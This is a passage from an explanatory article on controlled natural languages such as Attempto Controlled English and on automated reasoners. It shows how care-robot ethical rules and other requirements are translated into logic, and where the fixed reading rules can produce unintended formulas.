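# Controlled natural languages for giving requests and ethical rules to automated reasoners

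## What controlled natural languages and automated reasoners are

A controlled natural language is a version of a language such as English with a restricted vocabulary, grammar or range of meanings, so that readers and programs have fewer ways to misunderstand a sentence. An automated reasoner is a program that takes statements in a formal logic and works out what follows from them, whether they contradict one another, or which situations would satisfy them all. Together, they let a person write a request or an ethical rule in readable sentences and have a program work out the consequences. Researchers have built such systems for database queries, business rules and the conduct of robots.

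*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) works out rules for a robot that helps people with care needs to get dressed at home. The robot has cameras, voice recognition and a link to the home's automation system, which lets it open and close the curtains. Respect for the user's autonomy suggests that the robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to. But the user is often half dressed, and respect for privacy is then a reason to keep the curtains closed. The finished rule has two layers of exception. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why. If the undressed user is also highly distressed, the robot opens them. The team calls rules like this SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural.

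A human carer could follow that rule as written, but a program needs someone to define its words first. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, had to separate two meanings of "tells" before translating the rule into logic. When the user tells the robot to do something, "tells" means asking, and when the robot tells the user that the curtains must stay closed, it means saying. Sentence structure can also be ambiguous. In "A man sees a girl with a telescope", either of them may have the telescope. Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn (2008), in *Attempto Controlled English for Knowledge Representation*, compare this with "A man sees a girl with a green dress", which has the same grammar but which nobody misreads, because people know what dresses are for. A reasoner lacks that knowledge unless someone supplies it. When a sentence has two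 readings with different consequences, someone or something has to pick one before the reasoner runs. If a translation program picks one without reporting its choice, whoever wrote the rule may never find out which reading was used.

### Formulas and what follows from them

Troquard and colleagues assign a letter to each piece of information in the curtain rule. Three letters stand for things the robot can sense: *a* for "the user asks the robot to open the curtains", *d* for "the user is dressed", *h* for "the user is highly distressed". Three more stand for obligations: *o* to open the curtains, *n* not to open them, *s* to say why they must stay closed. The rule then becomes

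(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". Read aloud: if the user asks and is dressed, the robot ought to open the curtains; if the user asks, is not dressed and is not highly distressed, the robot ought not to open them and ought to say why; if the user asks, is not dressed and is highly distressed, the robot ought to open them. A logic of this kind, in which each letter stands for a whole statement, is a propositional logic.

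That is enough for one robot and one user. A care home with forty residents would need forty copies of nearly every letter, and here first-order logic is more convenient, because its formulas describe objects, their properties and the relations between them. It adds two quantifiers, ∀ for "every" and ∃ for "there is". The first part of the curtain rule, generalised to all residents, is

∀x (Asks(x) ∧ Dressed(x) → OughtToOpenFor(x))

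or, in English, "for every x, if x asks and x is dressed, then the robot ought to open the curtains for x". The order of the quantifiers matters. Fuchs and colleagues give the sentence "Everybody loves somebody", which has two formalizations:

∀x ∃y Loves(x, y)

∃y ∀x Loves(x, y)

The upper formula means that each person loves someone, possibly a different person in each case. The lower one means that everybody loves the same person. The same ambiguity in "every resident has a carer on call" could leave a care home with one carer for all its residents.

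In logic, premises entail a conclusion (the conclusion "follows from" them) if the conclusion is true in every model in which the premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Logical Consequence* traces this definition to Alfred Tarski's work in the 1930s. A model for first-order logic consists of a non-empty collection of objects and an interpretation, which fixes what each name refers to and which objects have each property or stand in each relation. A single model in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false is therefore enough to show that an entailment fails. For example, in a model containing only two people, Ann and Ben, who love each other but not themselves, everybody loves somebody but nobody is loved by everybody. The upper formula therefore does not entail the lower one, although the lower one does entail the upper.

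In propositional logic, a model is simply an assignment of "true" or "false" to each letter. Suppose the robot hears the request and sees that the user is dressed. Every assignment that makes *a*, *d* and the rule true also makes *o* true, so the robot ought to open the curtains. Now suppose the camera fails and the robot knows only that the user has asked. Neither *o* nor *n* follows, because some assignments that make *a* and the rule true make *o* false, and others make *n* false. If the robot then detects severe distress in the user's voice, *o* follows again, because the rule now leads to *o* whether or not the user is dressed. Nobody wrote that consequence down, and the people who drafted the rule might not welcome it.

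### Theorem provers, model checkers and answer set solvers

A theorem prover tests whether a conclusion follows from a set of assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Automated Reasoning* (2001), a run ends when the program finds a proof, detects that there is none, or runs out of time or memory. Many provers work by refutation. They add the negation of the conclusion to the assumptions and look for a contradiction. In the curtains example, the first part of the rule is equivalent to ¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ o, where ∨ means "or". That is, the user does not ask, or is not dressed, or the robot ought to open the curtains. The prover adds *a* and *d*, which the robot has sensed, and ¬o, the negation of the conclusion. Combining the rule with ¬o leaves ¬a ∨ ¬d. Combining that with *a* leaves ¬d, which contradicts *d*. So ¬o is inconsistent with the other assumptions, and *o*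 follows from them.

Vampire, a widely used prover for first-order logic, searches for contradictions in this general way. According to *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025), it prints "Theorem" and a step-by-step proof when the conclusion follows, and "CounterSatisfiable" when it has established that the conclusion does not follow. It prints "ContradictoryAxioms" when the assumptions contradict each other. This distinction matters for ethical rules because contradictory assumptions entail everything, including both that the robot ought to open the curtains and that it ought not to.

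Vampire sometimes reaches its time limit without an answer. More computing power will not remove that possibility, because validity in first-order logic is undecidable, as *When Agda met Vampire* (2026) notes. This means no program can correctly answer yes or no every time it is asked whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A timeout is not evidence that the conclusion does not follow, and a robot's designers have to decide what the robot should do when one occurs. The propositional curtain rule avoids the problem because it has six letters, so a program can check all sixty-four assignments.

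A model checker tests whether a system's behaviour over time satisfies given properties. Its input is a description of the system as a set of states with transitions between them, and a property written in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson formulated the procedure, and Joseph Sifakis did so independently. The checker explores every possible run of the system and, according to *Model checking* (2019), either proves that the properties hold or produces a counterexample, a behaviour that violates one of them. Suppose the property is that the curtains never open while the user is undressed and calm. In one possible counterexample, the user, fully dressed, asks the robot to open the curtains, the robot finishes folding a shirt, the user starts to undress, and the robot opens the curtains. The robot's inference was correct when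 it made it, but it acted too late. A counterexample can also result from a mistake in the description of the system, so somebody has to check it. Model checkers are already used on rules like the curtain rule. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe one that looks for pairs of rules that no robot could always obey together.

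An answer set solver takes a program made of facts, rules and constraints and returns its answer sets, without needing a query. *Temporal Phylogenetic Networks and Logic Programming* contrasts this with Prolog, an older logic programming language whose users supply both a program and a query. Each answer set is a collection of statements that together satisfy the program, and represents one solution to the problem the program describes. Adding a constraint removes the answer sets that violate it, and an inconsistent program has none. Because a program can have several answer sets, these solvers suit requests with many acceptable outcomes, such as a week's care schedule.

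The rules of such a program can also contain a special "not", default negation, which treats a statement as false when the solver cannot derive it. Take the rule

open ← asks, not undressed

which means "open the curtains if the user asks and nothing shows that the user is undressed". With a broken camera and the single fact that the user has asked, the solver returns one answer set, and it contains "open". In the same situation the classical formula entailed nothing either way. Had the author written the condition as "dressed", without the "not", the curtains would have stayed closed. Either choice is easy to make by accident, and an English sentence such as "open them unless I'm undressed" gives little help in deciding between them.

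### What makes a language controlled

Carers, residents and lawyers know what the curtain rule should be, but few of them read formulas. According to Fuchs and colleagues, formal languages have unambiguous meanings and support automated reasoning but are remote from the subject and hard to understand, while natural language is easy to use and highly expressive but ambiguous and vague. Controlled natural languages are attempts to combine enough of the advantages of each.

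The standard account of them is a survey. Kuhn (2014), in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, collected 100 languages based on English and proposed a definition to cover them. A language is a controlled natural language if and only if it has four properties:

1. It has exactly one natural language as its base.
2. The most important difference between it and its base language is that it is more restrictive in vocabulary, grammar or meaning.
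3. It keeps most of the natural properties of the base language, so that speakers of that language can understand its texts intuitively and correctly, at least to a substantial degree.
4. It is a constructed language: somebody defined it explicitly and consciously.

Esperanto fails the first condition because it draws on several languages, and formal logic fails the third. The clipped jargon that surgeons or sailors develop among themselves fails the fourth because nobody designed it. Kuhn avoids the common description "subset" of English because many controlled languages depart slightly from English grammar, or add colours and brackets to make a sentence clearer.

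People have built controlled natural languages for three purposes. Of Kuhn's 100 languages, 45 aim to improve comprehension among human readers, especially those with different native languages; 22 aim to make translation easier or cheaper; and 54 aim to give formal notation a natural and intuitive appearance, so that a program can interpret or execute the text. The first two aims often occur together, but only three languages state both comprehension and formal representation as goals. Languages for giving requests and rules to automated reasoners have the third aim, formal representation. Languages with this aim come mostly from universities, whereas industry has concentrated on readable and translatable manuals.

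The three purposes also appeared in roughly that order. Basic English, which Charles Kay Ogden published in 1930 for international communication, allowed 850 root words and only 18 verbs, so "insert" became "put in". In the early 1970s, the machinery maker Caterpillar adapted the idea for service manuals used by mechanics in many countries, and aerospace companies later did the same. Another aim became easier translation, increasingly by machine. From the mid-1990s, researchers began to design many languages whose sentences could be mapped to formal logic. Programs had processed controlled texts before, but now they could interpret the texts and draw conclusions from them.

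Kuhn finds good evidence that the languages can help with all three of their intended purposes. For formal representation, the evidence comes from studies in which people used the tools or read the sentences. Most results were favourable, though those for one language, Rabbit, were mixed, and several of the favourable ones come from Kuhn's own experiments. Reading a rule correctly is also easier than writing one that captures what its author wants.

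### The PENS scheme

Kuhn also introduced PENS, a scheme for comparing such languages with one another and with English and logic. It sorts each language into one of five classes on each of four dimensions: precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity.

Precision is how fully a reader can get a text's meaning from the text alone. Expressiveness is the range of things a language can express. A language in class E1 lacks either general statements about "every" object or relations between two or more objects. E2 has both, E3 adds negation and general if–then rules, and E4 adds statements about all properties or relations. E5 covers anything one person can communicate to another. Naturalness runs from N1, where languages use symbols and brackets, to N5, where whole documents read naturally. At N4, each sentence is good English, but a page of them is clumsy and repetitive. Languages below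 N3 do not count as controlled natural languages.

A language's simplicity rating depends on how many pages a complete and exact description of it takes, leaving out its vocabulary. The rating is S5 if the description fits on one page, S4 if it takes up to ten pages, and S3 if it takes more than ten. Languages rated S2 or S1 cannot be described completely.

| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
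|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | P1 | E5 | N5 | S1 |
| Basic English | P2 | E5 | N5 | S1 |
| Sowa's syllogisms | P5 | E1 | N4 | S5 |
| First-order logic | P5 | E3 | N1 | S4 |
| Propositional logic | P5 | E1 | N1 | S5 |

English and propositional logic sit at opposite corners. "Sowa's syllogisms" is Kuhn's name for a tiny language that the computer scientist John Sowa took from Aristotle's logic. It has four sentence patterns, each with a fixed translation:

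- Every A is a B: ∀x (A(x) → B(x))
- Some A is a B: ∃x (A(x) ∧ B(x))
- No A is a B: ¬∃x (A(x) ∧ B(x))
- Some A is not a B: ¬∀x (A(x) → B(x))

Its scores match those of propositional logic except for naturalness, where it is three classes higher. So sentences that any English speaker would accept can be as precise as a formula. But the language can express very little. It cannot relate one thing to another, as in "the user asks the robot", so an author would have to state the curtain rule by turning whole situations into nouns and writing "Every dressed-asker is a curtain-opening-case."

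Among the languages Kuhn collected, the more precise ones tend to be less expressive (a rank correlation of −0.66) and less natural (−0.67). These correlations describe the languages people have chosen to build and don't rule out better combinations. Several existing languages, including PENG, combine P5 (fixed meanings), E3 (general rules with negation) and N4 (natural sentences). They score low on simplicity because their full descriptions take more than ten pages. Kuhn considers a perfect score of five on every dimension practically impossible.

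Classes P3, P4 and P5 matter most for a reasoner, and the sentence "A resident must receive an explanation" illustrates how they differ. In a P3 language, automatic interpretation is reliable, but the step from sentence to formula is not fully formal and may require background knowledge, rules of thumb or a question to the user. SBVR Structured English, a language for business rules, is in this class. Its standard allows "a" to mean "every" or "some", depending on context, so the sentence could concern all residents or one. A P4 language has a formal grammar, and a program can always compute the formula, or a short list of all the possible formulas, but how to reason with the result may remain open. Attempto Controlled English, which has an automatic translation into first-order logic, is in P4 partly because its definition does not fix the logic of words like "must". Whether "must receive"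 entails "may receive" depends on axioms that somebody adds. The definition of a P5 language also fixes the logic of such words, so what follows from a text is a purely mathematical matter.

The gap between P4 and P5 is wider for ethical rules than for a catalogue of machine parts, because ethical rules use "must" and "may" so often. Even P5 precision does not connect symbols to the world, a limit Kuhn sets aside because it affects every language, including formal ones. For example, a formula can determine exactly what obligations the robot has to an undressed user without settling whether a man in a dressing gown counts as undressed.

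## How a controlled English sentence becomes a formula

Every sentence in Attempto Controlled English (ACE) can be translated into a formula because ACE allows it only one meaning. The Attempto project at the University of Zurich began designing ACE in the mid-1990s for people who write software specifications but have no training in logic, so many of its examples involve customers, cards and codes. Fuchs and Schwitter's *Attempto Controlled English (ACE)* banned "must" and "can" as too vague, but later versions of the language allow both. Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules* (August 2013) now defines what a sentence means, and it assigns a single reading to constructions that are ambiguous in ordinary English.

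### From words to boxes to logic

The Attempto Parsing Engine, the program that does the translating, starts by looking up words. In "Every customer types a code", the words "every" and "a" belong to the grammar itself, but the other three need entries in a lexicon. In the format of Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Lexicon Specification*, the entries could be:

```
noun_sg(customer, customer, human).
tv_finsg(types, type).
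noun_sg(code, code, neutr).
```

The labels stand for a singular noun and for the "-s" form of a transitive verb, one that takes an object. The brackets contain the word as it appears in the text, followed by the symbol that will represent it in the formula, so "gray" and "grey" can share a symbol. Entries have no field for a definition, but noun entries include a gender, which determines the pronouns that can refer to the noun.

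The full lexicon has about 100,000 entries, according to Attempto's *APE Change Log*, and the parser comes with a reduced version of about 2,000. If a word isn't in the lexicon being used, the parser treats it as a typing error, suggests a correction and translates nothing.

The grammar then groups the words. It has about 200 rules, according to De Coi, Fuchs and colleagues in *Controlled English for Reasoning on the Semantic Web*, and Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Syntax Report* gives an abstract version of them. Rule 18 builds a sentence from a noun phrase and a verb phrase, here "every customer" and "types a code". Rule 59 builds a noun phrase from a specifier, such as "every" or "a", and a noun. Rule 45 joins a transitive verb to its object. "Types" could also be a plural noun, but then the sentence would have no verb and rule 18 could not apply.

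From this grouping the parser builds a discourse representation structure, a box that lists the things a text mentions and the conditions on them. The notation comes from a theory of meaning by Hans Kamp and Uwe Reyle. Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn (2009), in *Discourse Representation Structures for ACE 6.5*, give the boxes for every type of ACE sentence. On their pattern, "Every customer types a code" becomes two boxes with an arrow between them:

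| A | ⇒ | B, C |
|---|---|---|
| object(A, customer, countable, na, eq, 1) | | object(B, code, countable, na, eq, 1) |
| | | predicate(C, type, A, B) |

The letters along the top stand for things, and the conditions underneath describe them. A is a customer: something countable, with no unit of measurement ("na"), and equal in number to one. B is a code. C is the act of typing, which has its own letter so that a word like "quickly" has something to attach to. A letter introduced in the box to the left of an arrow means "every", and a letter introduced anywhere else means "there is". Copying out the boxes on that principle gives the formula below, where the dots stand for the last four entries of each "object" condition:

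∀A (object(A, customer, …) → ∃B ∃C (object(B, code, …) ∧ predicate(C, type, A, B)))

or, in a shorter notation that drops the details,

∀x (Customer(x) → ∃y (Code(y) ∧ Types(x, y)))

The long version makes nouns arguments of a single predicate, "object", so that one axiom can cover them all. First-order logic can generalise about objects but not about predicates, so if "customer" and "code" were predicates, an axiom about all nouns would need a separate copy for each noun. Attempto's parser can also write the formula in TPTP, a notation that Vampire and other theorem provers accept. Conditions from a second sentence go into the same structure, so "the code" can refer back to a code already mentioned.

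### Word order decides scope

A quantifier's scope is the part of the sentence that it governs. In ACE, the scope of "every" or "a" opens where the word stands and runs to the end of the sentence, so whichever comes earlier governs the other. Swapping them changes the formula:

Every customer types a code: ∀x (Customer(x) → ∃y (Code(y) ∧ Types(x, y)))

A customer types every code: ∃x (Customer(x) ∧ ∀y (Code(y) → Types(x, y)))

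The upper formula allows each customer to type a different code. The lower formula is true only if a single customer types every code, although in ordinary English the sentence it translates could also mean that each code is typed by some customer, not necessarily the same one.

Suppose the manager of a care home writes "A carer visits every resident", meaning that each resident should get a visit. Ann visits the twenty residents upstairs and Ben the twenty downstairs. A program that checks the visiting log against the formula reports a violation, because no single carer has visited all forty. The manager should have written "For every resident a carer visits the resident", since "for every" at the front of a sentence takes scope over everything after it, including any sentence joined to it with "and".

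A false alarm at least shows the manager that something is wrong. The opposite mistake, a rule weaker than the manager intended, can go unnoticed for a long time because it triggers no alarm. Suppose the manager writes "Every carer knows a code" with the front door in mind. As with "Everybody loves somebody", the parser produces the weaker of the two formulas, which is true even if each carer knows only the code to her own locker. To require a shared code, the manager has to write "There is a code that every carer knows."

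### "A" means "there is"

In English, "A cat is an animal" is a statement about cats in general. In ACE it means that there is a cat that is an animal. Likewise "A carer is a first-aider" becomes

∃x (Carer(x) ∧ FirstAider(x))

and one trained carer on the staff is enough to make it true. If the rule is about all carers, it has to start with "every".

This is easy to get wrong because "a" behaves differently after "if". "If a resident asks then the robot opens the curtains" applies to every resident who asks, as its author would expect. The logic is the same as before, since "if there is someone who asks, the curtains open" is equivalent to "for everyone, if that person asks, the curtains open". In the boxes, the resident's letter appears to the left of the arrow. But someone who has written twenty working rules beginning "If a resident …" has good reason to expect that "A resident receives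 an explanation" will also cover every resident, when it covers at least one.

### "With a code" belongs to the verb

A phrase that begins with a preposition always modifies the verb in ACE, not the noun next to it. For "A customer enters a card with a code", the parser introduces a customer A, a card B, an act of entering C and a code D, and adds the condition

modifier_pp(C, with, D)

which attaches the code to the entering. Nothing connects it to the card. If someone then asks whether a customer has entered a card that carries a code, the answer doesn't follow. Phrases with "of" are the exception: "the code of the card" does attach to the noun. Fuchs and Schwitter suggest two ways to rewrite the sentence. "A customer enters a card that carries a code" works because a clause with "that", "which" or "who" always modifies the noun just before it. If the customer enters both things, the sentence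 should be "A customer enters a card and a code."

With "every" in the sentence, the same rule can change how many people it applies to. Take "The robot wakes every resident with a visitor." The author probably means

∀x (Resident(x) ∧ HasVisitor(x) → RobotWakes(x))

in which having a visitor is a condition for being woken. ACE attaches "with a visitor" to the waking, so the phrase moves to the other side of the arrow. The robot now has to wake all forty residents, and do so each time with a visitor. "The robot wakes every resident who has a visitor" restores the condition.

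### "And", "or" and the comma

"And" binds more tightly than "or", as in most logical notation. Suppose a bank wants every client to type a code, whichever colour of card the client has, and writes "Every client inserts a red card or inserts a blue card and types a code." With *r*, *b* and *c* for the three actions, ACE reads the requirement on each client as

r ∨ (b ∧ c)

and a client with a red card needs no code. A comma before "and" reverses the order: "Every client inserts a red card or inserts a blue card, and types a code" becomes

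(r ∨ b) ∧ c

Of the eight ways to assign true and false to the three letters, five satisfy the version without the comma, and three of those also satisfy the version with it. In the other two, a client inserts a red card and types no code. The unintended reading, without the comma, is again the weaker one.

Many people put commas where they would pause, and such a comma can produce the wrong formula, just as a missing one can. The Syntax Report gives an example in which "A or B and C or D" groups as A ∨ ((B ∧ C) ∨ D), whereas "A, or B, and C or D" groups as A ∨ (B ∧ (C ∨ D)). If A and B are false and D is true, only the version without commas is true.

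Attempto's rules settle several similar questions of grouping:

| Sentence | Reading in ACE | Wording for the other reading |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who enters a card manually types a code. | The customer enters the card manually. | A customer who enters a card types a code manually. |
| A customer inserts a card that is valid and opens an account. | The customer opens the account. | A customer inserts a card that is valid and that opens an account. |
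| It is false that a bell rings and a door opens. | No bell rings, and a door opens. | It is false that a bell rings and that a door opens. |
| A man sees a dog of Mary and John. | The dog belongs to both of them. | A man sees John and a dog of Mary. |

The row about the bell matters most for anyone who writes prohibitions. ACE parses "It is false that the oven is hot and the kitchen is empty" as two statements, that the oven is not hot and that the kitchen is empty, rather than as a ban on leaving a hot oven unattended. A reasoner that accepts these statements as premises will treat the kitchen as empty even when someone is in it. Repeating "that" after "and" makes the sentence a ban on the combination. By contrast, "then" covers everything joined on after it, so in "If the alarm rings then the robot stops and a carer comes", the carer's arrival also depends on the alarm.

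### Plurals act as a group

"Two girls lift a table" can mean that two girls lift one table together (the collective reading) or that each girl lifts a table on her own (the distributive reading). ACE always uses the collective reading. In the box, a single letter with the number 2 stands for the pair, and there is one act of lifting. For the distributive reading, the writer has to say "Each of two girls lifts a table." The parser then adds a condition that picks out the members of the group and gives each of them her own act of lifting.

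Hospitals often want two nurses to check each prescription independently. In ACE, "Two nurses check every prescription" means that the nurses check together. Because "two nurses" comes before "every", it also means that the same pair checks every prescription in the hospital. "For every prescription each of two nurses checks it" gives the intended meaning, but few people would arrive at that wording without knowing the rules.

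In *Controlling Plural Ambiguities in Attempto Controlled English (ACE)*, Schwertel worked out how to add plurals to the language, which until then had only singular nouns. The collective reading became the default so that writers would not have to mark it every time. Schwertel still thought it best to avoid plurals wherever possible, which remains sound advice for rules, but some statements need them because some properties belong only to groups.

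### What a paraphrase can reveal

All these misread sentences are grammatical, so the parser doesn't report their ambiguity as an error. The main safeguard is the paraphrase. After translating a text, the parser can turn the result back into ACE in a different form, which the writer can compare with the original. Fuchs and Kaljurand (2006) say in *Attempto Controlled English* that the paraphrase should show how the parser interpreted scope, references and function words such as "a".

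*Paraphrasing controlled English texts* (Kaljurand 2009) describes a paraphrase that uses as small a part of the language as possible. It replaces "every" with "if … then", splits long sentences and removes passives and pronouns. "A dog is an animal" comes back as "There is a dog. The dog is an animal.", so anyone who meant dogs in general should notice the mistake. The manager's rule about visits would come back as something like "There is a carer X1. If there is a resident X2 then the carer X1 visits the resident X2." This is ugly, but it shows clearly that one carer has to visit every resident.

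The paraphrase is less useful for the door code. "If there is a carer X1 then the carer X1 knows a code" is correct, but a manager thinking of the front door can still read "a code" as the code for that door.

A paraphrase can also fail to reveal an attachment mistake. Early versions of the parser marked groups with curly brackets, so "John enters a card with a code" came back as "John {enters a card with a code}". The brackets are meant to show that "with a code" modifies "enters". But they would enclose the same words if it modified "card", so they help only a reader who already knows the convention. Kaljurand's paraphrases have no brackets. They come in two versions, one that uses "if … then" and one that keeps "every". Kaljurand lists as a general problem that a paraphrase is sometimes identical to the original. One example is "Every airline charges a passenger with an overweight-luggage",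 where ACE attaches "with an overweight-luggage" to "charges". An author who meant a passenger with heavy luggage would probably take the identical paraphrase as confirmation of that reading.

Kaljurand tested the "if … then" version on 2,421 texts from the parser's own test set. It paraphrased 88% of them correctly, meaning that parsing the paraphrase produced an equivalent box, which a program can check. 9% of the paraphrases were identical to the original. The 88% figure doesn't measure how often people notice a misreading. The paraphraser did not yet cover plurals with "each of", so the writer who had just corrected the rule about nurses could not have used it to check the correction. Attempto's *APE Webclient Help*, from 2008, calls the paraphrase experimental and warns that it is missing for some plurals.

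### Fixed rules, menus and guesses

A parser could instead work out every reading of a sentence and then choose among them. Schwertel calls this "generate and test", and objects to the number of readings. "Four men lift three tables" has two plural phrases, each of which can be collective or distributive, giving four combinations. Either phrase can take scope over the other, which doubles the number to eight. If both are collective, scope makes no difference, so two of the eight are the same, leaving seven. Some linguists add an eighth, cumulative reading, as in "600 Dutch firms bought 5000 American computers", where the firms may have bought the computers in any groupings as long as the totals are right. Ending the sentence with a "with" phrase could double the number again.

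When a sentence has more than one interpretation, the user or the system has to choose one. Some systems have shown users all the interpretations and let them pick, which Schwertel considers a burden on the user. Others have tried to pick the most plausible interpretation using knowledge of the context, but Schwertel thought that knowledge would be very difficult, if not impossible, to write down. According to De Coi and colleagues, Boeing's controlled English, Computer Processable Language, resolves ambiguities in a "smart" way intended to give acceptable results in most cases.

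A parser can postpone the choice between readings by producing an underspecified representation, a single structure that leaves details such as scope to be resolved later. When Schwertel was writing, there were no well-developed methods for reasoning directly with such structures. Most techniques listed all the readings first, which brought back the original problem.

ACE is designed to exclude some ambiguous constructions and interpret the rest by fixed rules, leaving the writer to accept the result or rephrase it. Because the rules are fixed, the same text will produce the same formula next year, and an auditor who knows them can work out what any sentence means without running the parser. A system that guesses from context, even a very good one, offers neither guarantee. But the rules ignore plausibility, so a writer who doesn't know one of them will make the same mistake every time it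 applies.

Schwertel's objection to asking the user is weaker for ethical rules than for software specifications. A specification may have hundreds of sentences that change every week, while a care robot may have a few dozen rules that are written once and followed for years. The rules' author can answer a question such as "One carer for all the residents, or possibly a different carer for each?" in a few seconds. A tool also doesn't have to show all eight readings of a sentence. It could apply ACE's rules unchanged and ask only about the mistakes that writers make most often. Identifying those mistakes would require evidence about writers, which Kaljurand's test does not provide.

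### What still needs background axioms

The parser fixes the structure of the sentence: who does what to whom, what governs what, and how many things are involved. The content words remain only symbols, so if "card" becomes "flurb" throughout a text, the same conclusions follow, with flurbs in place of cards. Fuchs and Schwitter leave users to decide how to use a word, and to "bear the consequences".

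A reasoner cannot conclude from "A customer enters a credit-card" that a customer enters a card. The hyphen makes "credit-card" a single word with its own symbol, unrelated to "card". A person sees the connection at once, but the reasoner needs an axiom, which the writer can supply in ACE: "Every credit-card is a card." The writer also decides whether a library card or an expired card counts, though usually nobody thinks of this until a case comes up.

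Some of the missing knowledge is about language rather than cards. De Coi and colleagues describe RACE, a reasoner for ACE with auxiliary axioms that supply such knowledge, including how plural nouns relate to singular ones. For example, if a sentence states that two codes are valid, the box represents a group of two codes as valid, and RACE needs a further axiom to infer that each code is valid. Users can control which conclusions RACE draws from collective plurals, because this kind of inference isn't always correct. If two carers lift a resident together, it doesn't follow that each carer lifted the resident alone.

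Prepositions need axioms as well. The rule about "with" makes the phrase modify the verb, but the condition modifier_pp(C, with, D) is the same whether a carer opens a door with a key, with a colleague or with great care.

The formula may also omit the order of events. Human readers take "The carer knocks and enters the room" to mean that the carer knocks first. Fuchs and Schwitter noted in the 1990s that the order of such sentences carries information about time. But logical conjunction has no order, and the boxes that Fuchs and colleagues give for "A screen flashes and blinks" don't specify which happens first. A carer who enters and then knocks therefore satisfies the formula, unless the author adds the order explicitly.

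The parser determines only where "must", "should" and "may" go in the formula. It puts what the carer must do in a separate box and marks the box as necessary. Fuchs and colleagues define no general meaning for "should" and "may", and leave the interpretation to each application. RACE, the reasoner built by ACE's own designers, doesn't accept any of these words, so it can't use a rule about what a robot must do, even if the parser accepts it.

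## Helping people write sentences the system accepts

Reading a controlled language takes little training, because nearly every sentence in it is also an ordinary English sentence. Writing one is harder, because English offers dozens of ways to express most thoughts and the parser may accept only two or three of them. A rejected sentence can look as simple and clear as an accepted one.

In *On Systematically Building a Controlled Natural Language for Functional Requirements*, Veizaga, Alferez and colleagues (2020) describe Rimay, a controlled language they designed for analysts at Clearstream, a financial services company in Luxembourg. One analyst there once wrote that certain old data "must be archived for at least 10 years", which Rimay doesn't allow. It has no verb "archive", because its designers considered the word a near-synonym of "store" and kept only "store". It also requires the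 writer to name who or what stores the data before the verb, so the sentence can't begin with "the data must be". A writer can run into both restrictions in one sentence, though someone who reads "The System must store the data" in a finished document has no reason to suspect that either exists.

In a doctoral thesis on controlled English, Kuhn discusses three remedies: error messages, editors that show which words may come next, and text generated from menu choices.

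### Error messages

The simplest remedy is to let people write what they like and then tell them what went wrong. But a parser can only detect that a sentence is invalid, and the same error can have several causes. For example, a rule for a care robot might mention the event "UserFallen" when the robot's list of events contains only "HumanOnFloor". The parser reports an unknown name whether the writer misremembered the existing one or wanted a new event and forgot to define it.

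Messages also tend to use the grammar's own terms, and "noun phrase expected" helps only people who know what a noun phrase is. The software that generated Rimay's editor also generated its error messages, and Veizaga and colleagues found that people without technical knowledge had trouble understanding them. The team was rewriting the messages when the study came out. To write useful messages, somebody has to anticipate the common mistakes and explain each one. Even then, the writer sees the message only after finishing the sentence, and the next attempt may fail for a different reason.

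### Menus of permitted next words

A predictive editor parses a sentence while the writer is still composing it, and after each word it lists the words that may follow. A tiny grammar is enough to show how:

1. A sentence is a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop.
2. A noun phrase is "a" or "every" followed by a noun.
3. A noun phrase can also be "a" or "every", a noun, "who" and a verb phrase.
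4. A verb phrase is a verb that takes no object.
5. A verb phrase can also be a verb that takes an object, followed by a noun phrase.

The nouns are "carer" and "resident". "Sleeps" takes no object and "visits" takes one.

The editor keeps a list of the grammar rules it has started but not finished, and records its position in each. Before the writer enters the first word, the editor has started rule 1, which needs a noun phrase. Rules 2 and 3 build noun phrases that begin with "a" or "every", so the menu contains those two words. If the writer picks "every", both rules need a noun next.

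After "Every carer", rule 2 is complete. Rule 1 now has its noun phrase and needs a verb phrase, so the editor starts rules 4 and 5 and puts "sleeps" and "visits" on the menu. Rule 3 is still unfinished and needs "who", which goes on the menu as well. The same procedure gives the rest:

| Text so far | Needed next | Menu |
|---|---|---|
| Every carer | "who" or a verb phrase | who, sleeps, visits |
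| Every carer visits | a noun phrase | a, every |
| Every carer visits a | a noun | carer, resident |
| Every carer visits a resident | "who" or the end of the sentence | who, full stop |
| Every carer who visits a resident | "who" or a verb phrase | who, sleeps, visits |

The last two texts end in the same three words but have different menus. In "Every carer who visits a resident", those words complete only the clause that starts with "who", and rule 1 still requires a verb phrase saying what such a carer does. An editor that checked only the last three words would offer a full stop there, which would leave the writer with a fragment.

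With a lexicon of 100,000 words, a complete menu of nouns would be too long to be useful, so the writer has to narrow it by typing the first few letters. Rules for a single robot or application need far fewer names, and an editor can show them all. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) worked with nine sets of SLEEC rules. Each set had 23 to 54 events, such as meeting a patient, and 11 to 42 measures, which are values the system can read, such as whether the patient is stressed.

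A menu of permitted words does not stop people from writing grammatical sentences that mean the wrong thing. The manager from the previous section could still build the faulty rule "A carer visits every resident" from the menus above. The correct rule begins with "For every resident", but the menu shows only the options for the next word, so nothing on the screen explains why "for" would be a better first word than "a". A predictive editor therefore still needs the parser's paraphrase beside it.

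### Text generated from menu choices

In the third remedy, which researchers call conceptual authoring, the writer chooses from menus instead of composing a sentence. The program stores a formal structure with gaps in it, displays the structure as English, and fills the gaps with the writer's choices.

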